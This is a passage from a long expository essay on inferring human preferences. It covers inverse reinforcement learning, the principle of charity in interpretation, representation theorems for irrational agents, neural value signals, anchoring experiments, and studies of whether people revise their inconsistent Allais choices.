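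They assumed that a character plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because a character could be perverse in every task. So they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they assumed the characters were nearly optimal, and trained the network on perfect planners before it saw the characters' behaviour. In the other, they assumed they knew what the characters wanted in some tasks, and used those tasks to learn the biases.

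To test each method, they found the best possible plan for the rewards it had inferred and measured how much of the true reward that plan earned. The table gives averages over all character types.

| Method | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume that the characters plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Assume that they follow the logit rule | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
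| Learn biases and rewards together, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn biases and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last figure is about what pursuing randomly chosen rewards would achieve. Yet this method was the best of the five at predicting what the characters would do when the researchers moved the walls. For a character who planned perfectly, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the same method with a near-optimal start. It found combinations of planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour very well, but the rewards had almost nothing to do with what the characters wanted.

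This was an early experiment with simulated characters, and using a neural network worsened the results. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner, they recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward from the perfect characters, compared with about 87% using the network. Modern networks would probably do better, but they would still need one of the two assumptions, because fitting behaviour more closely doesn't help distinguish competent characters from perverse ones.

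The assumption that we know what people want in some situations may be the easier of the two to defend. Filan mentions experimenters who pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one to anybody who maximises expected utility. But Ben, who has Allais preferences, doesn't maximise expected utility, so if we assumed he valued tickets this way, we would be assuming away one of the departures we wanted to study.

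Competitive games are another possibility. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people's behaviour doesn't generally reveal their rewards, their beliefs and how much they discount the future all at once. But if we assume that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, we can estimate their beliefs from their play, given some reasonable limits on what those beliefs could be. This would work for Cleo, who wants to win at chess, but not for the father who is letting his daughter beat him.

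*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) applies the same idea more generally, using examples with known rewards to learn how wants lead to behaviour. The result is hard to apply elsewhere because, as Shah and colleagues admit, people probably have different biases in different tasks. Someone's mistakes in a game may not tell us how they go wrong when choosing a pension.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that a person gets better at pursuing their goals over time. Changes in Cleo's play are then also evidence of what she wants, so an observer needn't assume that she plays well now. But the observer still has to assume that she is learning to do what she wants, because a player who wanted to lose and got steadily worse at losing would show exactly the same improvement in play.

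### How much does a wrong error model matter?

Nobody has a perfect model of human error, so it matters whether a roughly correct one is good enough. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a character made only random errors hurt the observer's inferences about what the character wanted far more than the character's actual bias did. When the observer used the correct error model, some biases even made the character's wants easier to infer. Random errors can be informative too. If Ana always chose the lottery over the bicycle, we would learn only that she likes the lottery better, but if she chooses it 69% of the time and we know her precision, we can work out how much better she likes it.

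*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to people who choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. However close our model is to how they really choose, there is a small bias that would make the inferred reward badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the maximum possible. But this bias is contrived, because it distorts the person's behaviour at exactly the actions we happened to observe.

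The encouraging result rules out such biases by requiring the person's behaviour to respond smoothly to their wants. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model.

The error in the model is a standard measure of how far the probabilities we assign to a person's acts are from the true ones. The constant c is larger when small changes in what the person wants greatly change what they do.

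The logit rule shows why c matters. Suppose Hana likes two teas equally, but takes the cup on the left 51% of the time out of habit. If we don't know about the habit, we will infer that she prefers the tea on the left by ln(51/49)/α, or about 0.04/α, where α is her precision. At a precision of 10, this error is a harmless 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a precision of 0.1, the error is 0.4, as large as the gap between Ana's piano and her bicycle.

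Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how people steered. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed too early, which misled an observer who assumed expert play. The estimates improved as the researchers made the assumed model of the players more accurate, and small errors in the model never caused a disastrous mistake.

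These results don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data given the true model of how a person chooses. They also need to measure how far the assumed model is from the true one, which they could do in the game because they knew where the pad was and that people were trying to land on it. With Gus, we would have to know what he wants before we could say whether the competent or the perverse planner is closer to the truth.

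Even when we have the right kind of planner, choices usually fit many reward functions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves this for people who plan ahead with some random noise, however much data we have. Suppose Gus can walk home through a park, and he values a reward one step later at 90% of what it would be worth now. We can add 9 to his reward for entering the park and subtract 10 from his reward for leaving it on the next step. When he decides whether to enter, the two changes add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so they don't affect his choices.

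This ambiguity is harmless if we have the right discount rate. But suppose Gus really values the later reward at 80%. The two changes then come to 9 − 0.8 × 10 = 1, which favours going through the park. If we multiply the 9 and the 10 by 100, an error of one percentage point adds 10, since 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in a wide class of models, an observer with a slightly wrong discount rate can infer a reward function that favours the wrong acts. Hong and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about discount rates by assuming that there is only one reward function to find.

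### What unlimited data would leave out

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thought we still wouldn't know how to work out what the person wants, even approximately.

We could use the table to predict everything the person does, but to give them better advice than they would give themselves, we need to know which of their choices are mistakes. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, and a perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce their good and bad choices without distinguishing between them. Christiano therefore wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

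He accepted that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally, but he doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. Recent work has found new assumptions to try but hasn't removed the need for them. *Supervised Reward Inference* still accepts that many combinations of reward function and planner fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple ones is not enough to identify the right one.

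We can do better if we already know something about a person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or want tuna and have misread the can. If we know that he hates anchovies, he has probably made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx adds that we can infer some of a person's values from others. If Miriam gets a flu vaccine, she probably values it because she wants to avoid flu. We would miss that reason if we only gave "vaccinated" a higher number than "not vaccinated". We can therefore infer a lot from a few reliable facts about what people want. But if we learned that the shopper hates anchovies by watching what he buys, we had already assumed something about how he chooses.

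Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether other facts could settle what someone wants. In their own example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her hand. But Bob is playing very confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls.

Calling makes sense if Alice wants the money and the cards lead her to expect a win. It also makes sense if she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and expects to lose because he seems confident. Her call therefore fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand.

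But suppose we could see the steps by which she decided. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half. If we found she was following the first procedure, we would have good reason to think she wanted the money. So even if a person's behaviour doesn't determine their reward function, something about how they produce that behaviour might.

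We would also have to know what each step represents. A programmer might label a number "chance of winning" when it measures something else, and nobody has labelled the steps in Alice's brain.

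## What could make it true that a person has a utility function they fail to maximise?

Suppose we looked inside Alice's brain and found a signal that grows with the size of the pot. Before we label it "how much she wants the money", we need to know what would make that label correct. Some philosophers would say that Alice wants the money if wanting it is part of the interpretation that makes the best sense of her as a whole. Many neuroscientists look for something more like a machine part, such as a group of cells that registers how much things are worth to her and helps produce her choices. On either view, she could want the money and still play badly. But there may be no utility function to find if, as some psychologists think, people often make up their preferences when asked.

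### Making sense of a stranger

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how we could understand a stranger whose language we don't speak. We can't tell what he means until we know what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was to assume that the stranger is mostly right and consistent by our own standards, a strong version of the principle of charity. He thought we had to assume this. If a man tells us that whales are fish, we can say he is wrong about whales, because he is right that they are huge and live in the sea. If he adds that they have feathers and nest in trees, he probably isn't talking about whales.

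Davidson, who had run experiments on choice in the 1950s, thought that attributing preferences to someone is like measuring length. If one rod seems longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we check our measurements. If someone's preferences seem circular, we should likewise check that we have understood what they are choosing between. We may decide that the preferences really are circular, as long as most of the person's other preferences make sense. But if nothing they did fitted together, we would have no reason to say that they preferred anything.

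In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and wants. Lewis thought the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does, and should be the ones a person with his evidence and upbringing ought to have. The perverse interpretation of Gus, that he hates soup and always orders it, fails the first test. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that Gus's behaviour can't rule this interpretation out. But for Lewis, these tests are part of what it means to want something, rather than guesses about a hidden fact, so an interpretation that fails them badly enough is false.

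In what Daniel Dennett calls the "intentional stance", we work out what something ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett thinks that if these predictions are reliably good, it really has those beliefs and desires. One of his examples is a chess program that, according to a rival programmer, "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to opponents, though no line of the code contained such a rule.

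On these views, Cleo has a goal that she pursues badly, because much of what she does besides losing her queen makes sense if she wants to win. Her errors can even be predictable, as long as enough of her other behaviour is sensible. Rubinstein and Salant's man, who always takes the holiday he will enjoy least, couldn't choose against his preferences in everything he does. Something else about him, such as what he tells his friends or how he looks when he gets home, would have to make more sense if he wanted the opposite of what he chose.

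Lewis's later paper *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980) describes a madman whose pain makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics. Lewis counted this as pain because the man is in the same state that makes other people groan and pull their hands away. If desires work the same way, one person's desires could always fail to lead them towards what they want, as long as the same kind of brain state usually does so in other people.

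### How irrational can someone be?

Charity can't require perfect consistency, because nobody could achieve it. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent by trying every combination of true and false. It couldn't have finished checking 138 independent beliefs by now, even if it had been running since the big bang and checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton.

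Cherniak proposed a weaker condition, that someone with particular beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things appropriate to them. In his example, a man lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. The man knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame, and he doesn't want to die, but he has failed to put these beliefs together. We can still say that he wants to live, because he acts on that desire at other times. Ben easily meets Cherniak's condition, even though two of his preferences conflict.

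Stephen Stich objected that when we interpret people, we rely on their similarity to us rather than their rationality. We find it easy to attribute beliefs to someone who makes a mistake we might have made ourselves, and hard when the mistake is strange, even if the two mistakes are equally irrational. This would explain why it seems natural to say that someone wanted the apple and gave in to the Mars bar. But it would also mean that what a person wants depends partly on who is interpreting them.

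Dennett and Stich argued in 1981 about a boy who sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass. When a customer gives him 25 cents, he hands back 11 instead of 13. He obviously wants to give the right change, and will be embarrassed when the customer complains. But it is hard to say exactly what he believes. Perhaps he thinks 25 minus 12 is 11, or that the lemonade costs 14 cents, but he would deny both if we asked. Dennett concluded that there may be no precise answer, because interpretation fails at the point where someone makes a mistake.

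The same may be true of Ben. Everything he does makes sense if he wants money and dislikes ending up with nothing. But the principle of charity doesn't settle which of his Allais preferences to correct, so it doesn't settle how much $500,000 is worth to him. An interpretation can therefore make it true that Ben wants money without giving him a utility function for money.

### Competence and performance

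L. Jonathan Cohen thought people's underlying ability to reason must be sound. He argued for this in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) using the linguists' distinction between competence and performance. An English speaker's competence is her knowledge of English grammar, but her performance may include mistakes when she is tired or the sentence is long.

Cohen argued that we get our standards of good reasoning by systematising ordinary people's considered intuitions. Psychologists describing people's competence have to start from the same intuitions, so they will arrive at the same standards. When people make mistakes in experiments, these must therefore be errors of performance, unless the people lack some specialised training or the experimenter has applied the wrong standard.

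If Cohen is right, people's errors could be systematic, as optical illusions are, without being part of their competence. But Stich and Richard Nisbett had already pointed out that many people still accept the gambler's fallacy after thinking about it, believing that tails is "due" after a run of heads. Cohen would have to call this good reasoning or explain why these people's intuitions don't count.

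Perfect competence in reasoning wouldn't amount to a utility function, just as knowing English grammar isn't enough to know what to say. Ben might fully understand the independence axiom and see that his preferences conflict, but he couldn't use the axiom to work out how much he wants $500,000.

### Measuring the desires of irrational people

The usual representation theorems do not apply to Ben because they require consistent preferences across all the options. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, proves a theorem that requires much less. It covers people who miss the logical consequences of their beliefs, whose confidence in different statements breaks the laws of probability, and who maximise expected utility only in a limited class of gambles.

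These gambles have one outcome if a statement is true and another if it is false. Following Frank Ramsey, Elliott first looks for a statement that the person thinks is as likely to be true as false. Ana prefers the piano to the umbrella. If she doesn't mind whether she wins the piano on heads and the umbrella on tails, or the other way round, her confidence in heads must be one half.

We can then use coin tosses to compare gaps between utilities. Take any four prizes, and suppose Ana likes a coin toss between the first and fourth at least as much as a coin toss between the second and third. If she is maximising expected utility, then

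½u₁ + ½u₄ ≥ ½u₂ + ½u₃, and therefore u₁ − u₂ ≥ u₃ − u₄.

With enough comparisons of this kind, and some technical assumptions, we can work out her whole utility function except for its unit and zero point. Finally, we use her utilities to find her confidence in any other statement P. If a gamble gives her a better prize when P is true and a worse one otherwise, her confidence in P is

[u(gamble) − u(worse prize)] / [u(better prize) − u(worse prize)].

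For example, if she likes "the piano if it rains on Saturday, otherwise the umbrella" exactly as much as the bicycle, her confidence that it will rain is 0.6.

Her confidence in P and in "not P" must add up to 1, and she must treat two statements alike if she believes they are equivalent. Apart from that, her beliefs can be very strange. In one of Elliott's examples, someone has a confidence of 0.75 in P but only 0.25 in "P or Q". This is like being 75% sure that it will rain on Saturday but only 25% sure that it will rain at the weekend. Such a person could want the piano more than anything and still bet on rain on Saturday when they could have bet on rain on either day.

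We might even use this method to decide which of Ben's Allais preferences is wrong. Let $2,500,000 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. Suppose he likes $100,000 exactly as much as a coin toss between $2,500,000 and nothing, so $100,000 has a utility of 0.5. Suppose he also likes $500,000 exactly as much as a coin toss between $100,000 and $2,500,000, so $500,000 has a utility of 0.75. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.7675 and Gamble 1 only 0.75, so he is wrong to prefer Gamble 1. The theorem allows this mistake because Gamble 2 has three possible outcomes and the axioms apply only to gambles with two.

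This works only if we trust Ben's choices about coin tosses more than his other choices. We are again being charitable, because we assume that he is rational in simple cases and judge his other choices by those. Elliott also assumes that people are neutral about risk in these gambles. If Ben dislikes coin tosses for their own sake, we will get his utilities wrong.

According to Elliott, the least plausible axiom is that all gambles on the same statement must imply the same confidence in it. If we drop this axiom, we can still work out the person's utilities, but we get only a range for their confidence. Eva gives an 80% chance a weight of 0.6 and a 20% chance a weight of 0.26. Suppose she also gives an even chance a weight of 0.5, so that we can measure her utilities correctly. She acts as if her confidence in an 80% event were 0.6 when she wins a prize if it happens, but 0.74 (1 − 0.26)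 when she wins if it doesn't. If her real confidence is a single number, she must be valuing at least one of these gambles wrongly.

So Eva could have a definite utility function that she systematically fails to maximise. But we would get the same numbers for Felix, who isn't making a mistake.

Elliott accepts that whether people satisfy even the weaker axioms is an empirical question, but he thinks most come close when they are sober and have time to think. We would also need to know beforehand which statements a person has opinions about. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) has since proved another theorem for partly irrational people, but that theorem measures their beliefs.

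### Looking like a maximiser

A representation theorem cannot by itself show that a person has the utilities it assigns to them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a cash machine as a human bank clerk with a tireless work ethic doesn't make it one.

They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences are perfectly consistent, is hit on the head. The blow gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences among actions unchanged. He wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still chooses to keep her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old utilities, which no longer match what he wants.

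Davidson might reply that this is impossible, because if Holmes never acts on his new desires, nothing makes it true that he has them. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and answer that it adds an assumption about how desires and choices are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply. They doubt that the connection is very tight. For example, people who know that cockroaches are harmless will still leave the room to avoid brushing one off a desk.

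If the connection is a fact about human psychology, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that they get more pleasure from the first bargain, but explanations like this make it trivial that people maximise utility.

A more modest claim is that if your preferences were consistent, we could use the theorem to work out your utilities. Meacham and Weisberg reply that you could become consistent in many different ways, and we have no evidence about which would happen. We could instead define utility as whatever the theorem assigns, but then Ben would have none.

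Elliott agrees that the older theorems require too much of people, and designed his own partly in response. But to apply it to Ben, we still have to assume that he decides about coin tosses by weighing up what he wants. Meacham and Weisberg would rather start from the everyday ideas of confidence and desire, and leave it to psychologists to find out how confidence and desire work.

### Three systems that disagree

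One proposal is that people have several systems for valuing things, only one of which resembles a utility function. Muehlhauser (2012), in *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, takes this idea from a chapter by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. The "model-based" system works out what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best results. The "model-free" system repeats whatever has worked before. The "Pavlovian" system approaches pleasant things and withdraws from unpleasant ones.

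Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for cheese, and then learns that the cheese has been poisoned. Its model-based system can work out that pressing the lever is no longer worthwhile. Its model-free system has stored only that pressing is good, so the rat may keep pressing. The Pavlovian system can be even less flexible. In a 1986 experiment, chicks kept running towards food that moved away when they approached and came closer when they retreated.

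Muehlhauser suggests that people might have a hidden utility function in the model-based system, which we would see in their choices if the other two systems didn't interfere. He adds that nobody knew how the three systems combine, or whether the model-based one uses a coherent utility function. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would be suspiciously convenient if we could ignore the other two, because someone might then discover that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!"

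A commenter on the post asked where the model-based system gets its goals. The system can predict that pressing the lever leads to cheese, but something has to make cheese worth having. If cheese is worth having because of hunger and pleasure, which belong to the more primitive systems, we can't remove those systems and keep the goals.

The proposal works better if all three systems serve the same wants. In a 1982 experiment by Christopher Adams, rats earned food pellets by pressing a lever, and then learned to associate the pellets with sickness. Rats that had earned only 100 pellets now pressed less, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing, although they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. We can identify this as a systematic mistake without inferring the rats' wants from their lever pressing, because we can see them refuse the food. But such habits are harder to produce in people.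 Sanne de Wit and colleagues tried in five experiments, reported in 2018, and failed each time.

### Neurons that track value

We could be more confident that people have a utility function if we could find it in the brain. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded hundreds of neurons in this region, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice, for example, some neurons fired about equally whichever it chose. Others tracked the value of just one of the juices, or which juice the monkey chose. The neurons' firing didn't depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared.

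In 2008, the same researchers used three juices, offering two at a time. Most of the neurons responded to a juice the same way whichever other juice was available. We would expect this from a utility function, just as Ana's bicycle has a utility of 0.6 in every lottery.

But the researchers inferred the value of each juice from the monkeys' choices. If we did the same with Joe, who takes whatever is at the front of the counter, we might find neurons that fire more for cake when the cake is at the front. Such neurons would help explain his choices but couldn't show that any of them was a mistake. Showing that would require a value signal that is sometimes stronger for an option he didn't choose.

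In *Neuronal Origins of Reduced Accuracy and Biases in Economic Choices under Sequential Offers* (2022), Weikang Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa reported that when monkeys saw two juices one after the other, instead of together, they chose the second more often than its value justified. Neural activity suggested that this bias arose when the monkeys compared the offers, after they had valued them. According to the value signals, the monkeys ended up with less value than they could have had. If those signals measure what the juices are worth to the monkeys, this is good evidence that an animal can have stable values for a few outcomes and still systematically fail to choose the best one.

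Other scientists doubt that the brain normally stores such values. *Does the Brain Calculate Value?* (Vlaev, Chater, Stewart and Brown, 2011) argues that much of the evidence fits better with people comparing options directly. In an earlier experiment, Ivo Vlaev and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to avoid electric shocks. People offered more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were mild than when they were severe. They also offered more when they had more money in hand. These results are hard to explain if people assign each shock a fixed value.

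Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv go further in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021). They suggest that animals often learn directly what to do in each situation. A monkey could become more likely to choose one drop of grape juice over two of apple each time that choice turned out well, without calculating what either is worth. Neurons that seem to track value might then be tracking something correlated with it, such as how much attention the monkey pays to an offer.

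Experiments that change the signals are harder to explain in this way. In 2020, Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys looked at two offers. The monkeys' choices shifted in the direction we would expect if the current had increased the value signals. But *Taking Stock of Value in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Knudsen and Wallis, 2022) considers evidence that the region may hold a map of the whole task, in which value is only one of several things that matter.

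Even if the signals represent value, they might not form one stable utility function. Padoa-Schioppa found in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of offers. A neuron that fires at its maximum rate for three drops of juice when three is the largest offer may need ten drops to reach that rate when ten is the largest offer. If the rest of the brain corrects for this, it could be as harmless as switching from centigrade to Fahrenheit. If not, the value of an outcome depends on what else is on offer. These signals also cover only a few juices in one session, while Ana's utility function would have to cover everything she cares about, including pianos she has never played.

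We would also have to decide whether the utility function belongs to the whole person or only to a part of them. Wei Dai's forum post *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* imagines someone whose unconscious mind wants health, sex, status and power. The unconscious makes the conscious mind want other things, such as being good at number theory, when they would help it get these. If we treat the person as a single agent, being good at number theory is only a way of getting status, but the conscious mind wants it for its own sake until the unconscious changes its plans.

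One commenter on the post argued that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, so we can only find them by interpreting a physical system. Another replied that a thermostat clearly works to bring the actual temperature closer to a desired one. But suppose a thermostat always keeps the room at 22 degrees. It could be aiming at 22 and succeeding, or aiming at 20 and missing by two degrees. We can settle this by looking at its dial, because we know what the manufacturer meant the dial to do. We have no such knowledge about brains, so even a neuroscientist who has found the right cells needs some reason to treat them as the equivalent of the dial.

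### Prices from social security numbers

So far, we have assumed that people already have preferences when we ask about them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested this assumption with business students who could buy computer accessories, wine, chocolates and a book. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay. Chance decided which of the two answers would count, and some students actually bought the products.

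The students' social security numbers should not have affected their offers, because nobody's taste in wine depends on them. But students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $27.91 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the bottom fifth offered $8.64. For a cordless keyboard, the averages were about $56 and $16. Nearly all the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better of two wines. Ariely and colleagues therefore called the valuations arbitrary but coherent. An economist who saw only one student's answers might think they came from stable preferences.

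In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones and named the payment they would need to hear it again. Those who had first considered a higher price asked for more, but every group asked for more to hear the noise for longer. They had already heard a sample, so they had no reason to treat the first price as information about the noise.

These effects may be smaller than first reported. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects when they ran similar experiments with everyday goods in 2012. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the noise and found a much smaller effect, which could have arisen by chance.

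One explanation of the original results is that each student had a true value for the wine, perhaps $18, and the first price pulled their answer up or down. If so, both groups made mistakes, in opposite directions. Another is that the students had no exact value in mind and used the first price to make one up, so there was nothing to be mistaken about. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. Ariely and colleagues conclude that people's purchases don't necessarily reveal their true preferences in any sense that bears on what is good for them.

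Even on the second explanation, the students wouldn't have settled on just any price. Someone who could have settled on anything from $10 to $30 would still be making a mistake by paying $100. Elliott suggests representing incomplete preferences by all the utility functions that would complete them consistently. Some of those functions value this student's wine at $10 and others at $30. Paying $20 is a mistake under some of them but not others, while paying $100 is a mistake under all of them. The student can therefore choose badly without having one particular utility function.

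Sometimes people don't even know whether something is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would pay $2 to hear their professor read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them $2. They then told everyone that the reading would be free. About a third of the first group wanted to go, compared with fewer than one in ten of the second.

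Preferences that begin in this way may still last. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes people's preferences as malleable until they make a first decision and largely fixed afterwards. Someone could then acquire a utility function partly by accident and later fail to maximise it. A commenter on Wei Dai's post saw nothing wrong with this. People often fall in love because of a chance meeting, and they don't love each other any less when they think about how it happened.

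### Do people have goals at all?

Perhaps people don't have goals, let alone utility functions. In another online debate, one writer considered a robot that fires a laser at anything blue. The robot follows a rule about when to fire and has no goal, though we might think it wants to get rid of blue things. If someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, it keeps shooting at the hologram and never at the projector.

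The writer thought that some human urges are like this. Someone on a diet might feel tempted by a biscuit on the table. If there were no biscuit, but a button that would teleport one into his stomach, he would have no urge to press it. He would happily press a button that removed his craving for biscuits. By contrast, a boy who wants to be an astronaut would press a button that made him one, but not a button that stopped him wanting it, and he would be angry if someone distracted him until he had missed the deadline to apply.

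By this test, people do have some goals, and we can see why we might call the biscuit a mistake. But the goals people describe often have little influence on what they do. Someone may sincerely believe that helping others is the most important thing in life, yet give only a small part of their income to charity. One commenter on the post argued that if people don't meet some definition of having goals, such as obeying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, we should drop the definition.

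We don't need a utility function to say that a boy wants to be an astronaut and may go about it badly. But a utility function would also have to include how much time with his family he would give up to go into space, and how big a risk of dying on the way he would accept. He may not have an answer to either question until he has to choose.

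## Do people regard their own inconsistent choices as mistakes?

We could ask people which of their own choices are mistakes, instead of trying to work it out from the outside. Suppose we show Ben that his Allais preferences conflict, and he says that he got one of them wrong and changes it. The old preference then seems to have been a mistake by his own standard. If he understands the conflict and keeps both preferences, it is harder to say that he has made a mistake. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, similarly defines a way of behaving as rational for someone if they don't wish to change it after seeing an analysis of what they did.

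### How Savage changed his mind

Leonard Savage preferred Gambles 1 and 4, as Ben does, when Allais presented the gambles to him over lunch. He later set them out in a table as draws from a hundred tickets. We can shorten his table because the two situations differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles 1 and 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 in Situation 1, nothing in Situation 2 |
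| Gambles 2 and 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 in Situation 1, nothing in Situation 2 |

In both situations, Savage's choice matters only if he draws one of the first eleven tickets. He is then deciding whether to give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error".

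The table makes the original preferences look less attractive. When we describe the gambles in percentages, Gamble 1 stands out because it is certain, while an 11% chance and a 10% chance look almost the same. The table shows that the 1% difference in Situation 2 comes from the same ticket that seemed so dangerous in Situation 1.

The independence axiom didn't determine which of his two preferences Savage should change, but he also had a reason to give up Gamble 4 rather than Gamble 1. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. Someone with the opposite preference who looked at the same table would have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, Savage's preference implies that $500,000 had more than 10/11 of the utility of $2,500,000 for him.

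The blog post *The Noble Savage* (2010) retells the story with Savage giving in at once and announcing he made a mistake. In his own book, Savage was less certain and admitted that he still felt drawn to his first answers. Dietrich and colleagues think he reasoned his way to consistency by looking at the gambles in a new way and finding that he preferred something else, without first assuming that rational people obey the axiom. They accept that he could sensibly call this correcting an error. But it doesn't show a fault in the mental process that produced his first answer, which is what behavioural economists usually mean by an error.

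### Arguing with people about their choices

Savage had spent years defending the axiom he broke, so we can't assume that other people would react as he did. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon reported an experiment in which he gave business executives choices designed to tempt them into breaking several axioms, then discussed the conflicts with them and let them change their answers. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) count this among the early evidence that people want to correct circular preferences. They also point out that experiments from this period were small, paid people little or nothing, and often relied on the experimenter to guide the discussion. In a guided discussion, an executive might agree with the experimenter just to be polite.

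Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to be fairer to both sides in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave 29 people a version of the Allais gambles, with no real money at stake. Those who broke the axiom then read an argument like Savage's for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read an argument like Allais's for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

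Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated this experiment with 147 people and real payments.

| First choices | Argument they then read | Obeyed the axiom afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people broke the axiom | Savage's | 32 | 28 |
| 87 people obeyed the axiom | Allais's | 54 | 33 |

Savage's argument persuaded about half of the people who had broken the axiom to obey it, but Allais's argument persuaded more than a third of those who had obeyed it to break it. The total number breaking the axiom rose only from 60 to 61. If the researchers had used only Savage's argument, they might have concluded that the people who changed their choices had made a mistake and were glad to correct it.

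The arguments did change how people broke it. At first, Allais's pattern wasn't clearly more common than the reverse, in which people take the risk in the first situation and play safe in the second. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. Half of the 32 people who switched to Savage's view had started with the reverse pattern, which nobody seems to have a good argument for. So people may be more willing to give up an inconsistent choice when they can't think of a reason for it.

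In a survey about investing for retirement, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball described the same decision in different ways, pointed out where people's answers conflicted, and let them reconsider, all without discussing the axioms. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) report in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that people who saw a simple lottery beside a two-stage version of it tended to revise their answers in the direction that the independence axiom requires.

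### Letting people choose the rules

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which conflicts to point out. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which rules they wanted to follow. They showed 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, a set of rules in which coloured circles stood for lotteries. For each rule, participants could let it choose for them or choose for themselves. For example, if someone picked A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would pick A over C for them.

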